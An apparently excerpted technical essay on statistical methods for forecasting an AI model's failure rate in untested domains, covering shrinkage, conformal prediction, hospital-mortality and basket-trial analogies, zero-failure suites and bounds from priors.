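All these methods predict a single observation from a new group, but the evaluator wants the domain's failure rate. For pass/fail results, the prediction set is usually either "pass" or "pass or fail", which tells the evaluator little. With ten domains, the weight at infinity is 9.1%, more than the 5% error that a 95% set allows, so the set always includes both outcomes. The methods would be more useful if graders scored the severity of each response, because the methods could then bound the severity of the next response in a new domain. To bound a failure rate, the evaluator can treat each suite's result as one observation, which gives the 1/(k + 1) rule again.

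### A few results from the new domain

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) shows that even limited information from a new environment can make prediction sets smaller. It also proves that no method can guarantee coverage separately for each environment without further assumptions. A guarantee for new domains in general therefore may not hold for a specific domain such as medical advice.

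Hierarchical conformal prediction can't use early results from the new domain directly. It requires exchangeable groups, and an evaluator who stops after 20 prompts in the new domain has chosen that number differently from the sizes of the other suites. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by assigning the new group the size of a randomly chosen larger group and removing that larger group from the comparison. About half of the early observations help adapt the prediction to the new group, and the rest join the comparison. The observations the new group would still need to reach its assigned size count as infinitely extreme.

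Their method keeps the 1 − α guarantee if group sizes are unrelated to the data within the groups. Writing more prompts for riskier domains would violate that condition, and it can also distort the estimate of A.

The two-level model can incorporate early results from the new domain by ordinary shrinkage. With 50 prompts there, V is 0.02, B falls from 1 to 0.45 and the standard error falls from 0.165 to 0.107. If the AI failed two of the 50, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5% to 9.8%, instead of from 0 to 13.5%. The approximation is rough with so few failures, but 50 prompts in the new domain still reduce the uncertainty about it far more than 18,000 prompts spread across another 90 suites elsewhere.

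### Domains as the sample size

An evaluator who can't test the new domain should spread prompts over more domains. If the example's 2,000 prompts had been split into 20 suites of 100, with the same pooled mean and Â, the upper predictive limit would have been 12.1% instead of 13.5%. The probability that the new domain is worse than every tested domain would have fallen from at most 9.1% to at most 4.8%.

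Spreading the prompts over too many suites makes A harder to separate from sampling error, because each suite is smaller. In the 20-suite design, A would be only about 2.4 times V, closer to the settings where Partlett and Riley found poor coverage. But for predicting a new domain, the relevant sample size is the number of domains, so the ten suites supply ten observations of how failure rates vary, whether each contains 200 prompts or 20,000.

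## When domains are not exchangeable

Testing more domains improves the forecast for an untested domain only if that domain is exchangeable with the tested ones. It rarely is, because evaluators choose domains for reasons that are often related to the failure rate, such as expecting trouble or finding the answers easy to grade.

A systematic difference between tested and new domains causes an error that more data from the tested domains can't reduce. In the ten-suite example, the estimated variance Â is 0.024, so the standard deviation is 0.155 on the arcsine scale. Suppose new domains have the same spread but a mean one standard deviation higher, so a typical new domain has a failure rate of 6.8% instead of 3.4%. Even if the evaluator knew the tested domains' mean and variance exactly, a 95% predictive interval would contain only 83% of new domains. About 17% would have failure rates above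 its upper limit, instead of the intended 2.5%.

### How the choice of suites biases the forecast

| Reason the domains differ | Likely error in a forecast for a new domain |
|---|---|
| Evaluators built suites where they expected failures | Too high |
| Evaluators built suites where testing is cheap | Usually too low |
| Several suites are nearly identical | Too close to the repeated domain, with too narrow a range |
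| The developer trained the model against the suites | Too low |
| The new domain is new because it is unusual | Usually too low, with too narrow a range |

Testers looking for dangerous behaviour might write suites on weapons, fraud and self-harm. The pooled mean would then overstate the failure rate in untested domains such as recipes or spreadsheets. This error is cautious, but it could lead a company to restrict harmless uses.

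Models tend to fail less often in domains that are easy to grade. Software can grade arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and much computer code, so these domains have many test suites. Developers can also use this grading to train the model, which probably lowers its failure rate there. Domains that need expert graders, such as tax planning, get fewer suites and less of this training.

When a developer trains against a suite, the model may learn the suite's particular prompts, and the suite then understates the failure rate even in its own domain. Training may also make the model safer in that domain but not in untested ones. Either way, the forecast for a new domain is too low. Evaluators often build suites on dangerous subjects where they expect failures, which raises the forecast, and developers then train against those suites, which lowers it, so the direction of the net error may be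 unknown.

Near-identical suites make the estimated spread too small. If the true rates of the tested domains have an average pairwise correlation of r, the variance among them averages A(1 − r) instead of A. Suppose five of ten suites cover the same domain under different names, and the other domains are unrelated. Ten of the 45 pairs have a correlation of 1, so r is 0.22 and the estimate of A is 22% too low on average. The repeated domain also gets half the weight in the pooled mean, which is only as precise as an average of 3.3 independent domains.

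A domain may also lack a test suite because nobody used the model that way until recently. For example, users may have just gained a tool that lets the model make payments. Unfamiliar inputs probably raise the failure rate, and the spread in failure rates among established domains is little help in estimating by how much.

### Heart-attack deaths at small hospitals

The best-documented case of this problem comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Its Hospital Compare website reported each hospital's death rate within 30 days of a heart attack, which averaged about 15% nationally. Some hospitals treated only a few heart attacks a year, so Medicare used a two-level model. Each patient's log-odds of dying were the sum of a hospital effect and terms for the patient's risk factors, such as age. The model assumed that all hospital effects came from one normal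 distribution, so it shrank the effects of small hospitals almost all the way to the national average.

But heart-attack mortality was lower at hospitals that treated more patients, according to *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions* (Ross, Normand and Wang, 2010), which analysed 734,972 heart-attack admissions to 4,128 hospitals. *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2010) checked Medicare's model against the records of 208,157 patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model significantly underestimated deaths at low-volume hospitals, and adding the number of heart-attack patients each hospital treated significantly improved its predictions.

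In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2017) measured the error with newer data. They fitted their version of Medicare's model to two years of records and used it to predict deaths in the next six months. Each hospital in the lowest-volume fifth had treated at most 23 Medicare heart-attack patients in three years. The researchers matched each of the 1,302 patients at these hospitals with five similar patients at high-volume hospitals.

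| | Deaths at low-volume hospitals | Deaths among matched patients at high-volume hospitals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted by Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted after adding volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's model predicted about 68 fewer deaths at the low-volume hospitals than the 369 that occurred. It predicted a gap in death rates of 1.5 percentage points between the two groups, but the actual gap was 8.5 points. Patients at low-volume hospitals were older and sicker, and in the model these differences accounted for nearly all the excess deaths. After matching removed the measured differences between patients, most of the excess at low-volume hospitals remained.

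George and colleagues ask whether the average risk that the model assigned to small hospitals was "a discovery or an assumption", and conclude that it was a mistake. Each small hospital had too few patients to show that its own estimate was wrong, but together they had plenty, and their combined death rate was clearly above the prediction. The comparison doesn't prove that low volume causes deaths, since the matched patients may have differed in ways that the records don't show, but the model's predictions for the group were wrong either way.

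The simplest repair replaces the common mean with one that depends on volume:

mean hospital effect = γ₀ + γ₁ log(volume + 1).

The estimate of γ₁ was −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096. At that estimate, the same patient's odds of death are about 37% higher at a hospital with 23 cases than at one with 467. George and colleagues also tried more flexible models, with a curved relationship, a spread that varied with volume, and data on staffing and facilities. These predicted the held-out deaths better overall, but the straight-line model came closest for the low-volume group.

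The researchers blame the belief that shrinkage can do no harm, which they trace to Stein's paradox. The James–Stein theorem covers a special situation, and even there shrinkage can lower total error while giving estimates that are consistently too low for a recognisable group. Glance (2020) reports in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* that a white paper for Medicare's administrators and a committee of statistical societies recommended considering more specific shrinkage targets to address the problem.

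### Small suites in neglected domains

Small suites can produce the same error. An evaluator may have only 20 prompts in a minority language because few people on the team speak it. If the developer also had little training data in that language, the model probably fails there more often. Because the suite is small, its estimate shrinks the most toward a mean set by domains that got more attention, and is likely to be too low.

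Suppose the evaluator in the ten-suite example adds ten more suites of 20 prompts, all in neglected domains, and records two failures in each, an observed rate of 10%. If the evaluator keeps the earlier pooled mean of 3.4% and Â of 0.024, the shrinkage factor for each new suite is 0.68 and its estimated failure rate is 5.2%.

No single suite's result contradicts the shrunk estimate of 5.2%, because a model with that failure rate would fail at least two of 20 prompts about 28% of the time. But across all ten suites, the model failed 20 of 200 prompts, when the shrunk estimates imply about 10 failures. If those estimates were right, the chance of at least 20 failures would be less than 1%. An evaluator can do this check for any group of suites defined before looking at the results, such as the smallest, the newest or those in languages other than English.

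The bias reverses if evaluators write the most prompts for domains where they expect failures. The small suites then cover the safer domains, and shrinkage overestimates their failure rates.

### When precision predicts the true rate

The hospital and suite examples both violate the assumption that an estimate's precision carries no information about the true value. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2024) calls this assumption prior independence. It also failed for Brown's batters.

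Chen's main example is the Opportunity Atlas, which estimates how children from low-income families in each US census tract fare as adults. One measure is the chance that a Black child from a relatively poor family reaches the top fifth of incomes. Tracts with few such children have noisy estimates, and they tend to be wealthier and offer better prospects. So ordinary shrinkage pulls their estimates toward a mean that is too low for them.

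Chen's method, CLOSE (short for conditional location-scale empirical Bayes), lets the mean and variance of the prior depend on the standard error. Written with the sampling variance V, they are

m(V) = E[z | V]

A(V) = E[(z − m(V))² | V] − V.

The first line is the average result among estimates of similar precision. The second is the variance of those results around that average, minus the part due to sampling error. The analyst estimates both as smooth curves. If the prior is normal, the shrunk estimate has the usual form with a different target and weight for each level of precision:

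estimate of μᵢ = Bᵢ m(Vᵢ) + (1 − Bᵢ)zᵢ, where Bᵢ = Vᵢ/(Vᵢ + A(Vᵢ)).

Chen's preferred version estimates the shape of the prior instead of assuming it is normal. It subtracts m(V) from each result, divides by the square root of A(V), and estimates the shape from these standardised results. The prior's centre and width can change with the level of precision, but its shape must stay the same.

Chen compared the methods in simulations based on 15 measures from the Atlas. The table gives the median share of the possible reduction in mean squared error that each method achieved, with the raw estimates at 0% and the true prior at 100%. In the last column, the methods also used other information about each tract.

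| Method | Standard errors only | With tract features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary shrinkage, normal prior | 30% | 70% |
| Ordinary shrinkage, flexible prior | 51% | 80% |
| CLOSE, normal prior | 86% | 93% |
| CLOSE, flexible prior | 87% | 95% |

Letting the mean and variance change with precision mattered much more than dropping the assumption of a normal distribution. Without tract features, ordinary shrinkage did worse than the raw estimates on several measures. The James–Stein guarantee didn't prevent this, because the analysis gave precise estimates more weight in the pooled mean and variance. Those estimates came from tracts with different prospects, so the pooled mean was a poor target for shrinking the others.

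In a second test, Chen used each method to choose the most promising third of tracts in each of 20 metropolitan areas, and scored the choices on simulated held-out data. For three of the 15 measures, ordinary shrinkage chose worse tracts than the raw estimates did. The improvement from ordinary shrinkage to CLOSE was a median of 3.2 times the improvement from the raw estimates to ordinary shrinkage. CLOSE made almost no difference for average income across all groups, where precision predicted little once the analysis included tract features.

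These gains depend on having thousands of tracts. Ten suites are too few to estimate two smooth curves, and if all ten have 200 prompts, precision doesn't vary. With a few dozen suites of different sizes, an evaluator could fit a straight line in the logarithm of suite size, as George and colleagues did for hospitals. The arcsine scale is better for this because the standard error of a raw failure rate depends on the rate itself.

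CLOSE has no natural forecast for a new domain, because a domain without a suite has no standard error. The hospital formula does give a mean of γ₀ at a volume of zero, because log(0 + 1) is 0. But an evaluator who used it for a domain with no prompts would be extrapolating below the smallest suite size, and assuming that the domain lacks a suite for the same reason that other domains have small ones.

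### Shrinking toward a regression

Suite size is often a stand-in for something more informative, such as how much training data the developer had. If the evaluator can measure that directly, the pooled mean can become a regression. Robert Fay and Roger Herriot introduced this approach in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. With one feature x, the model is

μᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ N(0, A),

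and the shrunk estimate is

Bᵢ(β̂₀ + β̂₁xᵢ) + (1 − Bᵢ)zᵢ.

A now measures only the differences between domains that the feature doesn't explain. If the feature is useful, A is smaller and the estimates shrink further, toward a better target. Fogliato and colleagues' regression on the text of test questions had the same structure.

For a new domain with feature value x₀, the forecast is β̂₀ + β̂₁x₀. If the suites are equal in size, its variance is

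A + (A + V) × [1/k + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²].

The last term grows with the distance between the new domain and the average tested one. Suppose the ten suites have feature values from 1 to 10, and the feature reduces A from 0.024 to 0.010. The standard error of a forecast in the middle of the range is then 0.107 on the arcsine scale, against 0.165 without the feature. It rises to 0.123 at a value of 10 and 0.223 at 20, so the regression is less precise than the pooled mean when the new domain is far outside the tested range. The formula allows for error in the slope, but not for a relationship that stops being linear outside that range. For suites in different languages, the feature might be the amount of training text. Researchers have tested regressions on language features by predicting results in unseen languages.

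With only ten suites, a feature can also appear to explain differences in failure rates by chance. If an evaluator tries 20 irrelevant features that are unrelated to each other, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will seem to explain 40% or more of the variation. Using that feature would make A too small and the forecast too confident. Choosing one or two features before looking at the results reduces this risk.

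### Adding a level for groups

Some differences between domains are categories, such as answering questions and operating software tools. The evaluator can then give each group its own mean:

μᵢ ~ N(m_g, A_within)

m_g ~ N(m, A_between),

where m_g is the mean of the group that contains domain i. Each suite's estimate shrinks toward its group's mean, and each group's mean shrinks toward the overall mean m. This works well when the groups differ clearly and have enough members, as when Brown separated pitchers from other batters.

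How much the extra level helps with a new domain depends on whether the domain's group already has suites. Suppose ten suites fall into three groups, A_within is 0.008 and A_between is 0.016. For a new domain in a group with four suites, the standard error of the forecast is about 0.10. For a domain in a fourth, untested group, it is about 0.17, slightly worse than the 0.165 without groups. The 0.17 also leaves out the uncertainty in A_between, which has to be estimated from only three group means.

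The groups also have to be identifiable before testing. Suppose the evaluator puts suite 10 in a group of its own because it had 31 failures. The remaining nine suites have an estimated A of 0.0013, and the standard 95% interval for another domain of their kind narrows from 0–13.5% to 1.2–4.5%. The narrower interval is justified only if the evaluator can tell in advance that a new domain belongs with the nine. If suite 10 tested the model's use of software tools and the new domain doesn't involve tools, there is a case for using the narrower interval. But if suite 10 stands out only because of its result, the new domain could be another like it.

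### Letting a domain leave the pool

When the evaluator doesn't know which domains belong together, the data can help decide. Cancer researchers face the same problem in basket trials, which give one drug to patients with different cancers that share a genetic mutation. Each type of cancer is a basket. The drug may work in some baskets and not in others, and each basket may have only a dozen patients.

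The exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, or EXNEX, gives each basket a chance of leaving the pool. On the log-odds scale, the prior for domain i is

N(m, A) with probability π

N(aᵢ, cᵢ) with probability 1 − π.

The first line is the usual shared prior. The second is a separate prior that uses no data from the other domains. Analysts usually set π to 0.5 because they have little basis for another value. Bayes' rule then updates it for each domain, so a result far from the others makes the separate prior more likely.

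Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, simulated trials with five baskets of 13 patients. The response rate was 45% in baskets where the drug worked and 15% where it didn't. They set each method's threshold so that, if the drug worked nowhere, the method would wrongly declare it effective in 10% of baskets. They then measured the error rate in baskets where the drug didn't work when it did work in some of the others.

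| Method | Error rate, one effective basket | Highest error rate, two to four effective baskets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary two-level model | 16.9% | 42.1% |
| EXNEX | 11.8% | 16.1% |
| Modified EXNEX | About 10% | 11.2% |

The errors happen because effective baskets raise the estimates for ineffective ones. In an AI evaluation, safe domains could likewise lower the estimated failure rate of an unsafe one, leading the evaluator to wrongly declare it safe. EXNEX's highest error rate came from trials with four effective baskets and one ineffective one, which corresponds to one unsafe domain among four safe ones.

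Daniells and colleagues proposed the modified version themselves. It removes a basket from the pool if its observed response rate differs from every other basket's by more than a set cutoff. For the remaining baskets, it chooses π based on how similar their results are. The version in the table has a cutoff of zero, so a basket can share information only if another basket has exactly the same observed rate. This protects against errors but gives up much of the benefit of pooling. When the drug worked in all five baskets, this version detected the effect 89.8% of the time, compared with 92.2% for EXNEX and 88.0% for separate analyses.

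Pooling looked better when the researchers set each basket's true response rate to low or high at random, with equal probability. The ordinary two-level model reached the right verdict on all five baskets in 63% of trials and EXNEX in 64%, compared with 58% for separate analyses. A method can therefore do well on average and still have a high error rate for the particular mix of rates an evaluator cares about.

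For a domain with no data, EXNEX has nothing with which to update π. If the analyst fixed it at 0.5, it stays at 0.5 even if all ten tested domains fit the shared prior perfectly. Half of the forecast then comes from the separate prior, which the analyst also chose. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2025), in *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing*, give the usual settings:

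aᵢ = log(ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ))

cᵢ = 1/ρᵢ + 1/(1 − ρᵢ),

where ρᵢ is a plausible guess at the true rate. The variance cᵢ is the approximate sampling variance of the log-odds from a single observation, so even a small amount of data soon outweighs this prior.

Without data, the prior is so wide that it produces absurd forecasts. A guess of 2% gives a prior on the log-odds with a centre of −3.89 and a variance of 51. The separate prior then gives a 29% chance that the model fails on more than half of all inputs, and the full forecast gives about 15%. With a variance of 1, that chance would be almost zero. The suite results can't show which variance is better for a domain outside the pool.

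The 2025 paper studies new baskets that join a trial already under way, but these baskets do recruit patients. Sharing information with the existing baskets made it much easier to detect an effect in a new one, at the risk of more false positives. The researchers also found that a threshold chosen by assuming the drug works in no basket doesn't control errors when it works in some. They recommend choosing a threshold that controls the average error rate across several plausible combinations of baskets where the drug works and baskets where it doesn't. An evaluator with 20 or 30 prompts in a new domain could use the same approach to set a threshold for declaring the domain safe.

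### Restoring exchangeability with known features

A defender of pooling could reply that exchangeability depends on the information available, so adding information can restore it, as in Bernardo's drug example. Hospitals were not exchangeable to anyone who knew their volumes, but the differences that remain once volume is in the model might be. An evaluator could similarly include the known differences between domains in a regression and treat the remaining differences as exchangeable.

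This reply justifies the regression and grouping methods, but it has two limits. First, a sincere judgement that domains are exchangeable doesn't ensure that a 95% interval will contain the failure rates of 95% of new domains. Second, an evaluator who doesn't know that a developer trained against the test suites may reasonably treat tested and new domains alike, and the forecast failure rate for new domains will still be too low.

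The second limit applies even when the evaluator knows about the difference between the new domain and the tested ones. A regression can't estimate the effect of a feature that is the same in every tested domain. Every tested domain has a suite and the new one doesn't, and the developer may have trained against all the suites. The evaluator can sometimes create variation in training by keeping some suites secret from the developer, then comparing failure rates on those suites with failure rates on the others. But the evaluator can't create variation in whether a domain has a suite, because a domain without one has no test results to compare.

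The evaluator then has to assume a size for the remaining difference. If failure rates in new domains exceed those in tested ones by an amount with mean δ and variance τ² on the arcsine scale, the forecast has centre m̂ + δ and variance Â + SE² + τ². The usual interval sets both δ and τ to zero. Setting both to 0.1 raises the upper limit for the ten-suite example from 13.5% to about 20%.

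## When most suites record few failures or none

Regressions, groups and separate priors all need suites with enough failures to compare, but safety suites often record too few. If a model fails on 0.1% of inputs in a domain, a suite of 200 prompts will record no failures 82% of the time. With counts this low, the normal model can give absurd estimates, and even an exact model can't recover the whole prior.

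### How the normal model fails

The usual 95% interval for a rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this interval has zero width when a model passes or fails every question. They simulated benchmarks with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

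Coverage is far worse when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, with 200 prompts per suite, the interval contains the true rate only about 18% of the time, because every suite without a failure gives an interval from 0 to 0. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. For 0 failures in 200, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.9% and the Bayesian one from 0.01% to 1.8%.

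Pooling spreads the error to other domains. *Conducting proportional meta-analysis in different types of systematic reviews* warns that raw proportions near zero get too much weight in a pooled average because their estimated variances are close to zero. A suite with no failures in 20 prompts could outweigh one with ten failures in 2,000.

Suites with no failures are also a problem on the log-odds scale, because the log-odds of a zero rate are negative infinity. Analysts often add half a failure and half a pass to each suite to avoid this. A result of 0 failures in 200 tests then becomes a rate of 0.25%, and 0 in 20 becomes 2.4%. The smaller suite appears to have almost ten times the failure rate, although neither recorded a failure.

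Arcsine values are finite at zero failures but biased. If every domain has a failure rate of 0.1%, the arcsine values of 200-prompt suites average 0.027, which converts back to 0.018%. The double arcsine, a popular variant, has a further problem because converting its pooled value back to a proportion requires a single sample size, even when the studies differ in size. *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta‐analysis* (Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this problem with five studies.

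The normal model can even produce a very low estimate for a domain where testing clearly shows a high failure rate. Suppose 49 of 50 suites record no failures in 200 prompts and one records ten. The arcsine values have a variance of 0.0041, less than the 0.005 that the normal model attributes to sampling error. The estimate of A is therefore zero, the shrinkage factor is 1, and every domain gets the pooled mean of 0.002%, including the one where the AI failed on 5% of prompts. Yet if all 50 domains shared the overall rate of 0.1%, the chance of ten failures in any one suite would be less than one in a trillion. The error arises because the normal model assumes the full sampling variance even for suites whose counts barely vary.

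### When the estimate of A is zero

The estimate of A can also be zero when the normal model is correct. With ten suites and a true A half as large as the sampling variance V, the method of moments gives zero 26% of the time.

Estimates of zero between-study variance are common in medicine. Kontopantelis, Springate and Reeves (2013), in *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data*, calculated the standard estimate for 57,397 meta-analyses and got zero in 50.7%. Zeros were even more common in their simulations of studies with small or moderate true differences, which suggests that the estimate also missed real differences in many of the meta-analyses. Averaging the estimate over resampled sets of studies reduced the share of zeros to 31.2%, but this method overestimates the variance when there are very few studies.

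Low counts make the variance even harder to estimate. In *Interval estimation of the overall treatment effect in a meta-analysis*, Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2018) simulated sets of two to four small trials in which 5% to 15% of control patients had the event of interest. None of the 15 variance estimators they tested was reliable. Bias from the low counts created false differences when treatment effects were the same in every trial, and large sampling errors hid much of the variation when effects differed widely.

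One remedy is a prior on A that rules out zero. *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) describes a method by Chung and colleagues that adds a penalty to the likelihood to keep the estimate positive. For example, multiplying the likelihood by √A makes the product zero at A = 0. If ten suites vary exactly as much as sampling error predicts, this penalty raises the estimate of A from zero to V/2 and lowers the shrinkage factor from 1 to 0.67. The result depends on the penalty, so an evaluator should check how much a forecast changes under other reasonable penalties.

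### Exact models for counts

Another remedy is to model the counts directly. *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions* suggests that models of this kind may generally be better than transforming the rates first. The simplest is the beta-binomial model:

θᵢ ~ Beta(a, b)

yᵢ | θᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ).

The prior mean is a/(a + b). After y failures in n trials, the distribution for that domain's failure rate is Beta(a + y, b + n − y), with mean

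(a + y)/(a + b + n).

The prior acts like earlier test results with a failures and b passes. The shrinkage factor, (a + b)/(a + b + n), doesn't require an estimated sampling variance.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 99, so the prior mean is 1%.

| Suite result | Observed rate | Estimated rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 failures in 20 | 0% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 0 failures in 200 | 0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
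| 6 failures in 200 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| No suite | – | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Under the model, 0 failures in 20 trials is weaker evidence of safety than 0 in 200, but it doesn't count as evidence of danger, as it does under the log-odds repair.

When failures are rare, a Poisson distribution with mean nθ closely approximates the binomial. Pairing it with a gamma prior gives the gamma-Poisson model:

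θᵢ ~ Gamma(a, b)

yᵢ | θᵢ ~ Poisson(nᵢθᵢ).

Here b is the gamma distribution's rate parameter, the prior mean is a/b, and the estimate after testing is (a + y)/(b + n). The model also works when n measures hours of operation instead of prompts. A suite of size n records no failures with probability

(b/(b + n))ᵃ.

If failure rates across domains follow a beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 100, a suite of 200 prompts has a 33% chance of recording no failures. If every domain had the same 1% failure rate, the chance would be 13%. Variation between domains produces more suites with no failures and more with many.

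Count models also suit the ten-suite example used earlier. Matching the mean and variance of its counts gives a = 0.92 and b = 22.2. The estimate for suite 10 becomes 14.3%, and the upper end of a 95% predictive interval for a new domain is about 15%. The normal model gave 13.5% for both.

An exact likelihood still can't supply missing information. If the counts vary no more than a single shared rate would predict, the best-fitting beta prior has no spread, which is equivalent to an A of zero. If no suite records a failure, the likelihood is highest when every domain's failure rate is zero, so plain empirical Bayes would predict that the model never fails in a new domain.

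### Twenty suites with no failures

An upper limit is more useful than this estimate of zero. A domain with failure rate θ produces no failures in n independent trials with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 200 prompts, the limit is 1.5%. With the earlier design effect of 1.9, it rises to 2.8%.

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 suites of 200 prompts each and records no failures. If every domain has the same failure rate, the evaluator can treat the 4,000 prompts as one suite, and the upper limit on that rate is 0.075%.

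The limit is very different if a few bad domains account for all the failures. Let q be the share of bad domains, and suppose a suite in a bad domain would almost certainly record a failure. The probability that none of the 20 suites is in a bad domain is (1 − q)²⁰, which equals 5% when q is about 14%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 14% of domains are bad.

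The table gives the limits for different failure rates in the bad domains, assuming that the model never fails in the others.

| Failure rate in bad domains | Chance that a suite detects one | Upper limit on share of bad domains | Upper limit on average failure rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.075% | 14% | 100% | 0.075% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 77% | 0.077% |
| 0.5% | 63% | 22% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 87% | 16% | 0.16% |
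| 5% | Nearly 100% | 14% | 0.70% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | 14% | 7.0% |

The upper limit on the average rate varies almost a hundredfold, although the test results are the same in every row. Longer suites would help detect domains with low failure rates, but they wouldn't reduce the 14%, which depends only on the number of domains.

A test with no failures may reveal little. Suppose an evaluator runs 4,000 prompts across 20 domains, and the average failure rate over all domains is 0.1%. If every domain fails at that rate, the chance of seeing no failures is about 2%. If one domain in 50 fails at 5% and the rest never fail, the chance is about 67%, because the evaluator will probably choose 20 domains that never fail. If the average is known to be 0.1%, a result with no failures is therefore strong evidence that failures are concentrated in a few domains.

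The gamma-Poisson model shows the same pattern. With the prior mean fixed at 0.1%, the chance that all 20 suites record no failures is 2.6% when a is 1, 11% when a is 0.1 and 54% when a is 0.01. When a is smaller, most domains have rates near zero and a few have much higher ones.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the average. If every domain fails at 0.01%, the chance of a perfect result is also 67%, so the evaluator can't tell a model that is very safe everywhere from one that fails 5% of the time in one domain out of 50. More suites with no failures wouldn't help, because either kind of model would record at least one failure in about 2% of suites. The evaluator could probably tell them apart from the first suite with failures, which would typically contain about ten if failures were concentrated and almost always just one if they were spread evenly. But for a 95% chance of finding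 such a suite, the evaluator would need to test about 150 domains.

### What a few trials per domain can reveal

Even testing unlimited domains wouldn't reveal the whole prior if each had only a few trials. The probability of y failures in n trials is the average, over the prior, of a degree-n polynomial in the failure rate θ, so it depends only on the prior's first n moments (the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ). Priors that share these moments give the same distribution of failure counts. Ye and Bickel (2021), in *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint*, trace this result to a 1963 paper by Teicher.

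With one prompt per domain, the evaluator can learn only the average failure rate. An average of 0.1% could mean that every domain has that rate, or that one domain in 50 has a rate of 5% and the rest never fail. With two prompts per domain, both would fail in one domain per million in the first case and 50 per million in the second. The evaluator could then distinguish the two cases, but only by testing a huge number of domains.

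Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, measured how accurately an analyst can recover the prior. Their measure, the earth mover's distance, is the average distance that probability must move to turn the estimated prior into the true one. They proved that no method can guarantee an expected error below

1/(4n),

however many domains there are. This is 5 percentage points with five trials per domain, and 0.125 points with 200. Matching the first n moments achieves an error proportional to 1/n if there are enough domains. A histogram of the observed rates has an error proportional to 1/√n.

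Vinayak, Kong and colleagues proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) that maximum likelihood without an assumed shape for the prior does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor, when domains far outnumber the trials in each. With k domains and n trials in each, its error is proportional to 1/n as long as n is at most a constant multiple of log k, and to 1/√(n log k) for larger n. The proof for larger n applies only when n is below about k^(2/9). Ignoring constants, suites of 200 prompts would need about 20 billion domains to meet that condition.

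An evaluator with 20 suites of 200 prompts is in the opposite position, with few domains and many trials in each. Vinayak and colleagues note that when trials per domain far outnumber domains, the histogram's error is proportional to 1/√k, so only more domains would reduce it. The limit on moments matters more for expensive agent tests with only a few attempts in each domain.

These methods can work well with enough data. Tian and colleagues estimated how the chance of a late departure varied among 25,156 airline flights. Their estimate from ten records per flight closely matched the distribution calculated from the full data, which had at least 50 records per flight. But evaluators don't have thousands of domains, and serious AI failures are usually much rarer than late flights.

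A small error by this measure also doesn't guarantee an accurate upper tail. Suppose an AI fails half the time in one domain in a thousand and never fails in the rest. An estimated prior with every rate at zero would be off by only 0.05 percentage points, yet it would leave out the dangerous domain. The 0.125-point limit applies to the hardest possible prior, and priors concentrated near zero may be easier to estimate. Even so, the analyst's assumptions would have to supply most of the shape of a fat-tailed prior, which allows for rare domains with very high rates.

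Rates far below 1/n are also hard to tell apart. A 200-prompt suite has a 98% chance of recording no failures if the true rate is 0.01%, and a 99.8% chance if it is 0.001%. With thousands of suites, an evaluator could tell which of these is closer to the average rate. To estimate how much rates vary around that average, the evaluator would also need enough suites with two or more failures, which are far rarer than suites with one.

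### Using a range of priors

If the suites can't determine the prior, the evaluator can report results for a set of priors, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do. Their method, HIP-LLM, has three levels: individual domains, broad fields such as coding, and the whole language model. Within a field, the mean of the beta distribution has a beta prior and its strength has a gamma prior. The evaluator gives a range for each of the four numbers that define these priors, and the method tries combinations from those ranges to find its upper and lower bounds. It then uses the traffic mix to combine domain rates into field rates, and field rates into an overall rate.

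HIP-LLM can also estimate the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, which can be low even after a perfect test. For a single suite with a uniform prior, the chance of m more successes after n successes in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 200 successes, the chance that the next 200 tasks all succeed is about 50%.

The method treats broad fields as independent of each other. It also treats tasks as independent once the success rate is known, which requires a fresh session for each task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the effect of memory by raising the assumed success rate on BoolQ, the set of yes/no questions, from 91.5% to 94.5%. The results shifted smoothly, but this didn't test the main danger of correlated results, which is that they make the intervals too narrow.

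HIP-LLM can use results from tested domains to forecast a new domain in the same field, but its forecast for an entirely new field is just the assessor's prior. In the main experiments, the settings allowed a prior mean success rate anywhere from 8% to 92%. The forecast for a third field would stay at that range no matter how many coding and reasoning tasks the evaluator ran.

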